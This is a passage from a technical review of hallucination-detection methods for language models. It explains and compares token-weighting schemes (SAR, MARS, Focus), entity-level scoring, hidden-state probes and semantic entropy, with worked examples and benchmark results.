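Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, used the same comparison to find unsupported statements in existing hospital discharge summaries. They ran each summary through a model twice, once after the patient's hospital record and once without it. For every token they computed PMI and also split the fall in entropy into two parts:

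$$H_{\text{prior}}-H_{\text{with}}=(H_{\text{prior}}-H_{\text{without}})+(H_{\text{without}}-H_{\text{with}}).$$

Here $H_{\text{prior}}$ is the entropy with almost no context, $H_{\text{without}}$ the entropy given the earlier words of the summary, and $H_{\text{with}}$ the entropy given those words and the record. If the three values are 9, 4 and 1 bits, the earlier words removed 5 bits of uncertainty and the record removed 3. Xiao and colleagues interpret a token as fluent but ungrounded when the record removes no uncertainty about it. But the record also removes no uncertainty about most function words, which don't need its support.

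They therefore trained classifiers on experts' labels rather than using the difference alone. The classifiers used between 93 and 886 measurements per token, including the probabilities of neighbouring words and the model's internal activity. On 100 summaries written by doctors, where 7.3 percent of tokens were unsupported, the best classifier reached a PR-AUC of 0.60 with the model Mistral-7B. The best of eight existing methods reached 0.09 with the same model, barely above the 0.07 expected from guessing. On 100 machine-written summaries, where 2 percent of tokens were unsupported, the scores were 0.31 for the best classifier and 0.21 for the best existing method.

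Some of this advantage comes from supervision, because the existing methods did not learn from the experts' labels. The most consistently useful measurement was a with-and-without comparison of a quantity computed from the model's raw output scores before they become probabilities. But the change in this quantity accounted for under 3 percent of the gain in one type of classifier and about 5 percent of importance in another. The comparison evidently carries information about support, but the results don't show how well subtraction would work by itself.

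### Dropping stop words

A stop-word filter is cruder and needs no second pass. It removes every word on a fixed list of common words and averages the surprisals of the rest. The assumption is that uncertainty is only grammatical for the listed words and factual for the rest.

Both halves of this assumption can fail. The English stop-word list in NLTK, a widely used language-processing library, includes "the" and "of", but also "not", "no", "before", "after", "more", "few" and "only". Suppose a model has written "Dahl was" and divides its probability equally between "not" and "married". If it writes "not", that word has 1 bit of surprisal, all of it from uncertainty about whether Dahl was married. The next word, "married", may then be almost certain. The filter deletes "was" and "not", so the remaining words show hardly any uncertainty. If the whole answer to a question is "No", the filter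 leaves no words to score.

Removing negations and time words from the list would help, but any fixed list treats a word the same way in every sentence, even though "under" is grammatical in "under the circumstances" and a factual detail in "served under Napoleon". The filter also keeps all the surprisal of content words, including the part that comes from word choice, such as "painting" or "art".

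One safer use of stop lists is to mark where a new claim may begin, which doesn't remove any words. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims, uses NLTK's lists this way.

### Weighting words by how much they matter

Instead of keeping or deleting words, one can give each token a weight $w_t$ and compute

$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,s(y_t).$$

$U$ is the total surprisal when every weight is 1, and the average surprisal per token (length-normalised surprisal) when every weight is $1/T$. A stop-word filter sets the weights of stop words to zero and gives all other tokens equal weight.

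Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, choose the weights by deletion. Their method, SAR, removes one token at a time and uses a separate sentence-similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. If $g$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the question with the full answer and the question with the shortened answer, then

$$R_t=1-g(x\cup y,\;x\cup y\setminus\{y_t\}),\qquad w_t=\frac{R_t}{\sum_j R_j}.$$

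A model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume might answer "density of an object". "Density" alone answers the question, but "of" had a very high surprisal in this example, presumably because the answer could have stopped after "density". SAR gives "of" a low weight because deleting it hardly changes the meaning.

Duan and colleagues found that such cases add up. When a model with 13 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens contributed most of the surprisal in a plain sum. There were many more of them than relevant tokens, so this doesn't show that a typical irrelevant token was more uncertain than a relevant one.

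The main experiment used four chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and two sets of questions. Total surprisal, averaged over five sampled answers, predicted errors with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.675. Dividing by length lowered this to 0.644, while weighting tokens with SAR instead gave 0.678. The gain of 0.034 over the length-normalised score isolates the effect of SAR's weighting, because the weights add up to 1 in both scores. But the plain sum did almost as well as SAR, which suggests that length itself helped predict errors because longer answers were more often wrong.

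The full SAR method has another step, which lowers an answer's uncertainty when other sampled answers resemble it. That step alone reached 0.727, and adding token weights gave 0.724. In this experiment, nearly all of SAR's advantage over plain surprisal came from comparing answers. Combining the steps did help in a different test with a 30-billion-parameter model, where each reached 0.723 alone and the two together reached 0.748.

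### One sentence scored in different ways

Take the sentence "Dahl returned to Oslo before the war", with invented probabilities and weights.

| Word | Probability | Surprisal | On the stop list | SAR-style weight | Weighted surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 0.5 | 1 bit | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| returned | 0.125 | 3 bits | no | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| to | 1 | 0 bits | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0.5 | 1 bit | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
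| before | 0.25 | 2 bits | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the | 1 | 0 bits | yes | 0 | 0 |
| war | 0.5 | 1 bit | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total surprisal is 8 bits, or 1.14 per word. The stop-word filter keeps four words that total 6 bits, or 1.5 per word. Half of that total comes from "returned", where the alternatives might be "moved" and "went back". The SAR-style score is 1.3 bits, and "returned" contributes less than a quarter of it.

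The filtered average and the SAR-style score respond less to "before" than to "Oslo", although the truth of the sentence depends equally on both words. If the surprisal of "Oslo" rises by 2 bits, the plain average rises by 0.29, the filtered average by 0.5 and the SAR-style score by 1. If the surprisal of "before" rises by 2 bits instead, the plain average again rises by 0.29, the SAR-style score rises by only 0.2, and the filtered average doesn't change.

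The weight SAR gives "before" or "not" depends on the similarity model. If that model rates "Dahl was married" as close to "Dahl was not married" because they share most of their words, "not" will get too little weight. Deletion also gives too little weight to repeated information. Removing "Oslo" from "Oslo, the capital of Norway" loses little, because the rest still identifies the city.

### Weighting by contribution to the answer

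Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, tie the weights more closely to the question. To the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?", a model might reply "Mars is the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers it, and the rest repeats the question. For an answer of $L$ tokens, MARS sets

$$w_t=\frac{1}{2L}+\frac{u_t}{2},$$

where the importance values $u_t$ add up to 1. Half the weight is therefore spread equally, and the other half follows importance. If "Mars" has all the importance and each of the five words is one token, "Mars" has a weight of 0.6 and every other word 0.1, compared with 0.2 each under length normalisation.

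To find each phrase's importance, Bakman and colleagues use a model built to grade answers against a reference. They give it the full answer as the reference and the answer with the phrase missing as the attempt. A lower grade means the phrase is more important. A further step exaggerates the differences, so that a phrase whose preliminary score is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the importance. To save time, they trained a small model with 110 million parameters to predict the phrases and their importance in one pass, which adds about 1.5 percent to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model.

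Working with phrases instead of tokens matters because models split names. If "Shakespeare" becomes "Shake" and "-speare", nearly all the uncertainty is in the first piece. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TriviaQA, length-normalised probability had a ROC-AUC of 0.702, token-level MARS 0.725 and phrase-level MARS 0.751. Putting a phrase's whole weight on its most predictable token lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.699, while putting it on the least predictable token gave 0.751.

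MARS improved the ROC-AUC of the length-normalised score for all five models on all three sets of questions, by 0.028 on average and at most 0.058. It improved semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, by at most 0.015. On 415 medical questions, MARS raised the length-normalised score's ROC-AUC only from 0.624 to 0.629. All the methods scored low on these questions, which Bakman and colleagues think may be because medical answers need explanations several sentences long. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge to their training data, uses MARS as an uncertainty score.

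### Keywords, rare words and earlier doubts

Focus, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, combines a filter with two other corrections. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, who compare it with SAR on names and other entities, write it as

$$f_t=\mathbb{1}[y_t\in K]\Bigl(-\log\hat p(y_t)+2^{\hat H_t}+\gamma\sum_{j<t}a_{tj}f_j\Bigr).$$

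$K$ is the set of keywords, so all other tokens score zero. The term $2^{\hat H_t}$ converts entropy into an effective number of equally likely options, which is 1 when the model is certain.

The hats mark probabilities that Focus has rescaled by inverse document frequency (IDF), a number that is high for words found in few documents:

$$\hat p(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathrm{idf}(v)}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathrm{idf}(v')}.$$

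Suppose that after "returned to" a model gives "the" probability 0.5 and "Oslo" and "Hamar", a smaller Norwegian town, 0.25 each. "The" appears in nearly every document, so its IDF is close to zero. If the towns have equal IDFs, weighting by IDF raises each to about 0.5, and the surprisal of "Oslo" falls from 2 bits to 1. The bit removed measured uncertainty about whether a name would come next. But if Hamar's IDF is three times Oslo's, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 for Hamar and 0.25 for Oslo, although the model gave them equal probabilities. This makes common names look more doubtful, which could help catch a popular wrong answer but will also penalise a popular right one. The version in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.focus*, from the open-source uncertainty library LM-Polygraph, also ignores words below a minimum probability, presumably so that rescaling doesn't inflate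 very rare ones.

The last term carries forward uncertainty about earlier tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on previous tokens. The values $a_{tj}$ are attention weights, scaled to add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If "Oslo" has a score of 2 and gets half of the attention from a later date, it adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 to the date's score. The term is included because a model that has written a false statement may build further false statements on it, but the date gets the same penalty even if it is correct.

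In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that Focus achieved the best results to date on every measure they used. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports more mixed results from testing many methods on 12 datasets covering summaries, translation, questions and mathematics. In one set of results, Focus averaged 0.392 (higher is better), against 0.385 for perplexity and 0.357 for the probability of the whole output. Focus did much better than perplexity on one medical dataset (0.514 against 0.397) but worse on news summaries (0.276 against 0.329 on one set). Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their tests because fast modern implementations of attention don't make available the attention weights it needs.

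### Important words can still be wrong

SAR and MARS calculate a word's importance from the question and the model's own answer. If a model replies "Venus is the Red Planet", deleting "Venus" removes as much meaning as deleting "Mars" would from the correct reply. "Venus" rightly gets a high weight because it is the word to check, but the weight contains no evidence about whether it is correct, so that evidence must come from the surprisal.

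When the weights add up to 1, $U$ can't exceed the highest surprisal of any token. If a model gives every token of a false answer a probability of at least 0.9, the score is at most 0.15 bits, however the tokens are weighted. Weighting can also make a confident error look safer. In the Oslo example, suppose the city is wrong but the model gives it a probability of 0.97. The SAR-style score then falls from 1.3 to 0.82 bits, because the word with the most weight has almost no surprisal. Focus can raise the score of a confident false name through attention to earlier keywords that were uncertain, or through IDF rescaling when a rival name is much rarer.

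A weight also multiplies all of a word's surprisal, whatever its source. In "Dahl took her degree in painting", "painting" should get a high weight, but only 0.32 of its 2 bits of surprisal come from the choice between painting and sculpture. Increasing the weight multiplies the other 1.68 bits by the same factor.

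## Scoring names, dates and other factual spans

A detector can score only the entities in an answer, which are the spans that usually carry facts, such as names, dates, places and numbers. This leaves out uncertainty about the wording between them, and a reader can use the separate scores to see which detail to check.

### From a span to a single score

The detector first finds the spans. It can use a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks people, places, organisations and dates, or prompt another language model to list them. It then maps each span to the tokens that overlap it and combines their probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$ into one number. Common choices are the product $\prod_i p_i$, the geometric mean $(\prod_i p_i)^{1/m}$, the minimum, and the first probability $p_1$.

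Suppose a model has written that Dahl "studied under" and gives probability 0.2 to the name Halvorsen, 0.05 to Halden, and the rest to continuations that don't start with "Hal". Halvorsen consists of the tokens "Hal", "vor" and "sen". Both names start with "Hal", so its probability is 0.25. Given "Hal", the probability of "vor" is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. After "Halvor", only one name is left, so "sen" has probability 1. The whole name has a surprisal of 2.32 bits, 2 of which come from "Hal". Later tokens in a name are usually close to certain because the first token has already ruled out most of the other names.

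The table compares Halvorsen with a one-token name and with a year that the model splits into three tokens.

| Span | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal-vor-sen | 0.25, 0.8, 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Berg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 19-3-2 | 1, 0.8, 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1 |

All three spans have probability 0.2, but the geometric mean scores Halvorsen nearly three times as high as Berg, only because Halvorsen is split into several tokens. The first token's probability works for the names but not for the year, since rival years share their opening digits. The product gives all three spans the same score, but it penalises long spans such as full citations, just as it penalises long answers. The minimum works well when the uncertainty is concentrated in one token, but it understates uncertainty that is spread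 over several. For example, four tokens with probability 0.5 each have a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.06.

Papers differ in how they combine token probabilities into a score for a span. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses the geometric mean, on the grounds that a single improbable token, as in a misspelled drug name, typically indicates an error and that an arithmetic mean would hide it more. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) also uses the geometric mean, and compares it with sentence-level scores, which give every entity in a sentence the same confidence. For an older kind of model that labels words instead of generating text, it averages the confidence at the first token of each word. *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the minimum among its scores for computer code. In the medical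 and financial tasks, the model extracts entities from a given document, so these results may not carry over to names that a model recalls from training.

The low probability of "Halvorsen" could come from doubt about who taught Dahl or from other ways to continue the sentence, such as "the painter Halvorsen", and none of these combinations can distinguish the two.

### Where the errors are in 157 biographies

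Yeh and colleagues built the HalluEntity dataset to test whether token scores can find false entities. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 units that average 1.6 words. The labels come from FActScore, an earlier project that split each biography into short facts and checked them against the person's Wikipedia page. GPT-4o transferred these labels to the text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. For example, one sentence says a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. Wikipedia supports the date but not the place, so "March 9, 1941" is labeled true and "Ramos Mejia" is labeled false.

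Everything in the text gets a label. Words like "he" and "on" count as true by rule, as do words that a true and a false fact share, such as "was born". An "entity" in this dataset is therefore any meaningful unit, and many are function words. Fifteen percent of the units are false.

The error rate depends strongly on the kind of word. False units contained 36.2 percent of the numbers, 33.6 percent of the nouns, 30.9 percent of the proper nouns, 28.9 percent of the adjectives and 11.7 percent of the prepositions. These figures count words rather than units, and most exceed 15 percent presumably because false units tend to be longer. Prepositions have a lower rate partly because, under the labelling rule, they can be false only as part of a larger unit. People's names were wrong less often than other named entities, at 13.4 percent, probably because the prompt supplied the subject's name.

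Errors are also more common later in sentences. Among the first six words of a sentence, 9 percent were false, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 36 percent among the last six. Biographical sentences often start with their subject and end with the new detail, which may fully explain this pattern.

### True names look doubtful too

Yeh and colleagues computed five scores for every token and averaged each score over each unit. They used 17 open models, none of which had written the biographies, a complication discussed in a later section. The table below shows the results for Llama3-8B. "Likelihood" is plain surprisal, and the last two columns use the threshold that best balances precision and recall.

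| Score | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of 0.15, so likelihood and token entropy are close to useless here. Of every 100 units that likelihood flags, 18 are false, compared with 15 if units were flagged at random. The best threshold for CCP flags every unit, but CCP's PR-AUC suggests that its highest scores are more informative than likelihood's.

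The choice of score affected the results more than the choice of model. Across the 17 models, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Likelihood worked best with phi-2, which was one of the smallest models at 2.7 billion parameters. All five methods did badly on biographies with few errors. Where under a tenth of the units were false, the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.2.

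The main problem is that token scores are high for names, whether true or false. A correct film title is hard to predict even if the model has learned it well, because the sentence could have mentioned a different film. In one passage, Focus marked "American" and "A Bronx Tale" as suspicious although both were correct. Focus scores only keywords, and function words are nearly always true in this dataset, so some of its lead must come from telling names apart from function words, which is much easier than telling true names from false ones. In Yeh and colleagues' breakdown by entity type, Focus caught most false named entities but also flagged many true ones, which fits this explanation.

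SAR has the opposite problem and misses many false names. Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" hardly changes a sentence's meaning, so SAR gives neither token much weight.

Likelihood also raised more false alarms near the beginning of sentences, where errors were rare, and missed more errors towards the end, where they were common. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, the opening "Fernandinho began" had higher surprisal than "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" at the end. Claim-order uncertainty would produce this pattern, because a sentence can start on almost any topic, but few names remain plausible once it has mentioned a Ukrainian club. Focus partly corrects for this by carrying uncertainty forward from earlier words. As a result, it misses fewer late errors but also flags more late details that are true.

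The way token scores are combined into entity scores may add to the false alarms. A LessWrong post, *False positives in entity level hallucination detection*, found that correct names with several tokens were especially prone to them, and suggests that context may be lost when the scores are combined. Averaging alone should make false alarms less likely for long names, since the later tokens are nearly certain and lower the name's average surprisal, as they did for Halvorsen. Perhaps long names are rarer, with a first token surprising enough to outweigh the rest.

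Scoring only the names works somewhat better than averaging over a whole output. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), this raised the detection score for wrong entities from 0.531 to 0.594 on FRANK, a set of summaries with labelled errors. Using each token's rank among the alternatives instead of its probability gave 0.592. Probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, so a score based on ranks alone is useful in practice.

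### The tokens that decide the answer

When there is a question, it determines which span matters. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct. If a model replies that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, the exact answer is "Hartford". They prompted a language model to extract these tokens.

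They also used probes, which don't rely on token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at each token. Researchers train it on answers they know to be right or wrong. The table gives ROC-AUCs for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions (TriviaQA), on sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and on mathematics.

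| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score, whole answer | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token generated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The token scores in the first two rows are logits, the raw outputs the model converts into probabilities. Restricting them to the exact answer helped for trivia and mathematics but not for pronouns, while the probe improved on all three tasks. The probe worked best on the last token of the exact answer, whereas most of the uncertainty in a name's probability comes from its first token. This makes sense because the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole name, but the probability there covers only that token.

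Probes transferred poorly to other kinds of task. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it rarely beat the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, a score that needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several signals of correctness instead of a universal one. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) later removed the extraction step by training the detector to choose the most informative tokens.

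### Probes for invented entities

A long response has no single exact answer, so a probe needs labels throughout the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, produced these labels automatically. They gave models thousands of prompts designed to draw out specific details, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each response, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. Entities in the last two groups counted as hallucinated. Labelling cost about $0.70 per response.

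The labels are good but imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the entities it checked in the unaltered text.

The simplest probe they trained is linear. It computes

$$q_i=\sigma(\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b),$$

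where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$ in a layer near the end of the model, $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's own layers. Training minimises

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\ell(y_i,q_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}q_i\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a prediction $q$ when the label is $y$ (1 for hallucinated, 0 otherwise), $s$ runs over the labelled spans, and $c_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 elsewhere. The second sum uses only the highest score in each span, so the probe doesn't have to flag "born" when perhaps only the final "02" in "born in 2002" is wrong. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis moves from single tokens to whole spans.

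The probes run while the model writes and add almost no computation. In the comparison, every token-level method scored an entity by the token it flagged most strongly. These are the ROC-AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact (long factual answers), HealthBench (medical answers, which the probes never saw in training) and TriviaQA.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
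| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The TriviaQA figures are inflated for every method because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. The semantic entropy figures for long answers probably understate how well the method can perform. To compute them, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped these by meaning. A continuation may turn to another topic, so the score also includes uncertainty about which claim comes next. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well for trivia (0.81 to 0.89) and poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

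Perplexity does much better here than likelihood did on HalluEntity, even though HalluEntity includes easy function words. The two tests differ in several ways. Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score instead of the mean, and each model scored text it had generated. These results don't show how much each difference contributed.

Unlike the other methods, the probes have the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, so it matters how well they work on unfamiliar material. Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on trivia questions, but trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than the others on long answers. The LoRA probes also reached 0.88 on mathematics problems, which contain almost no entities. This is better transfer than Orgad and colleagues found, perhaps because the training texts were far more varied.

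A probe attached to one model could also score text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in ROC-AUC. The probe therefore can't depend mainly on the writing model's uncertainty when it generated the text. It seems to detect whether a detail fits the information stored in the model it is attached to. This may well be more useful than a token probability corrected for linguistic predictability, but it is a different measure, and the method avoids the problem of splitting the probability into parts.

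Even the best probe is not yet reliable. At a threshold that flags 10 percent of true entities, the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72 percent of the false ones in LongFact, against 30 percent for token entropy. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model abstain from a short factual question whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9 to 50.4 percent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1 to 19.1 percent, so it lost more than half of its correct answers.

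### Newer probes and checks against a source

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use one probe to find entities and another to judge them, and report that separating these tasks was critical for catching false entities reliably. They then trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct flagged details, using further probes to reward good repairs. The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the text that followed, 13 came from the repairs themselves, and only 10 came from the model making fewer errors unprompted.

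Probes have also worked on text written by another model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on observer models that had no access to the writing model's hidden states. On question-answering data from a different benchmark, the probes reached ROC-AUCs of 0.837 to 0.943, with weaker results on dialogue and summaries. All six models that wrote the training and test responses date from 2023, so it is unclear how well the probes would detect the subtler errors of current models. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improved on linear probes by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input, but still had difficulty transferring their probes to very different datasets.

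The best new result on HalluEntity comes from *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), which splits each sentence into small facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and uses an NLI model to check each one against a reference text. It doesn't use token probabilities or hidden states. The facts become progressively more specific, so if the reference supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", the method flags only "northern". It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.797 and a PR-AUC of 0.551, compared with 0.78 and 0.40 for Focus, which uses no reference, with Llama3-8B. The reference text thus barely improved the overall ranking, where easy function words count for a lot, but greatly increased the share of flagged units that were really false. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also checks entities against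 retrieved evidence, because a model's own knowledge may be out of date.

### A correct name in a false relation

A real entity can still be wrong in context. If Dahl was born in Bergen, "Oslo" is an error in "Dahl was born in Oslo", and both HalluEntity and Obeso et al. label such entities as errors. False statements are harder to handle when no single name is at fault. If Halvorsen taught Dahl but the model writes "Dahl taught Halvorsen", both names belong in the sentence and may be highly probable, but their roles are reversed. A wrong cause or a missing "not" can also make a statement false without any name being wrong.

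A score that covers only names can't detect such an error unless some of the model's uncertainty shows up in the probabilities of a name's tokens. Focus, for instance, missed more errors in verbs than plain likelihood did. Obeso and colleagues call these errors relational and consider them the main limitation of their approach. Their labelling system sometimes avoided this limitation by marking a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the election may not be. Half of the spans they examined had five tokens or fewer, but a tenth had more than about 13, and a span that long is closer to a claim than to an entity.

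## Semantic entropy

A low probability can reflect doubt about a fact or about its wording, and the score for a single span doesn't distinguish the two. Semantic entropy separates them by comparing several answers to the same question. It groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) revised it.

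### From sampled answers to shared meanings

The model first answers the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling. An NLI model then checks which answers share a meaning. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" do. The algorithm clusters the answers by taking them in order and comparing each one with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer joins the cluster it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. If all ten answers mean the same thing, this takes nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

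The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x).$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sums in practice cover only the clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$ found in the sample. Farquhar and colleagues rescale their probabilities to add up to 1:

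$$\hat p(C_k)=\frac{p(C_k\mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p(C_k)\,\ln\hat p(C_k).$$

The formula in the 2023 paper instead averages $-\ln p(C_k\mid x)$ over the distinct clusters, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting by probability gave much better results.

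A discrete version of semantic entropy estimates each cluster's probability from answer counts instead of token probabilities. If $n_k$ of the $M$ samples fall into cluster $C_k$, then $\hat p(C_k)=n_k/M$. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

### Ten answers about the capital of France

Suppose a model names the capital of France ten times.

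| Answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | Paris |
| It's Paris | 3 | Paris |
| The capital of France is Paris | 2 | Paris |
| Rome | 1 | Rome |

The entropy over the four wordings is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=1.28\text{ nats}.$$

Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. After clustering, nine answers mean Paris and one means Rome, so the entropy falls to

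$$-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.33\text{ nats}.$$

The missing 0.95 nats is uncertainty about how to say "Paris". The three wordings have an entropy of 1.06 nats, which is weighted by 0.9 because nine of the ten answers are Paris. Entropy over wordings would also be 1.28 nats if the model had named Paris four times, Rome three times, London twice and Madrid once, but clustering would not reduce it, because each wording would name a different city.

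### Thirty tests on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (biology and medicine), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic). They left out the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Each model answered in one sentence. The researchers computed entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, using GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, and used GPT-4 to grade a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1.

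| Method | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without clustering | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability it assigns to the main answer being true. The prompt includes up to 20 examples with known results. Embedding regression trains a probe on the last hidden state, using right and wrong answers. Its score dropped when the test questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, and its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) improved as models grew, so its disadvantage relative to semantic entropy may shrink with stronger models.

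These scores measure how well the method detects all wrong answers, including errors that a model repeats each time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

The advantage in the 2023 paper was much smaller. With a 30-billion-parameter OPT model on TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues measured 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for length-normalised entropy, though software bugs that the team later fixed had lowered the 2023 results. Counting the distinct meanings among ten samples reached 0.79. The samples contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's main answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. This count evidently captures much of the useful information, which helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version of semantic entropy worked about as well as the full one.

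### When two answers count as the same

Semantic entropy depends on clustering the answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues clustered them with DeBERTa, an NLI model much smaller than most of the models whose answers it clusters, and compared its decisions with 300 hand-made labels for each of two datasets. Its decisions matched the labels about 93 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 95 percent on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages.

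The NLI model needs the question as input along with each answer, since "Paris" alone makes no claim that could entail another. Even with the question, it can fail to separate answers that differ in context. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where their system hid a factual difference by putting "brain" and "central nervous system" in one cluster.

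Strict two-way entailment causes the opposite error when answers differ in detail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers formed two clusters and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. If a third of the samples give only the year, the entropy is 0.64 nats even though the answers are consistent.

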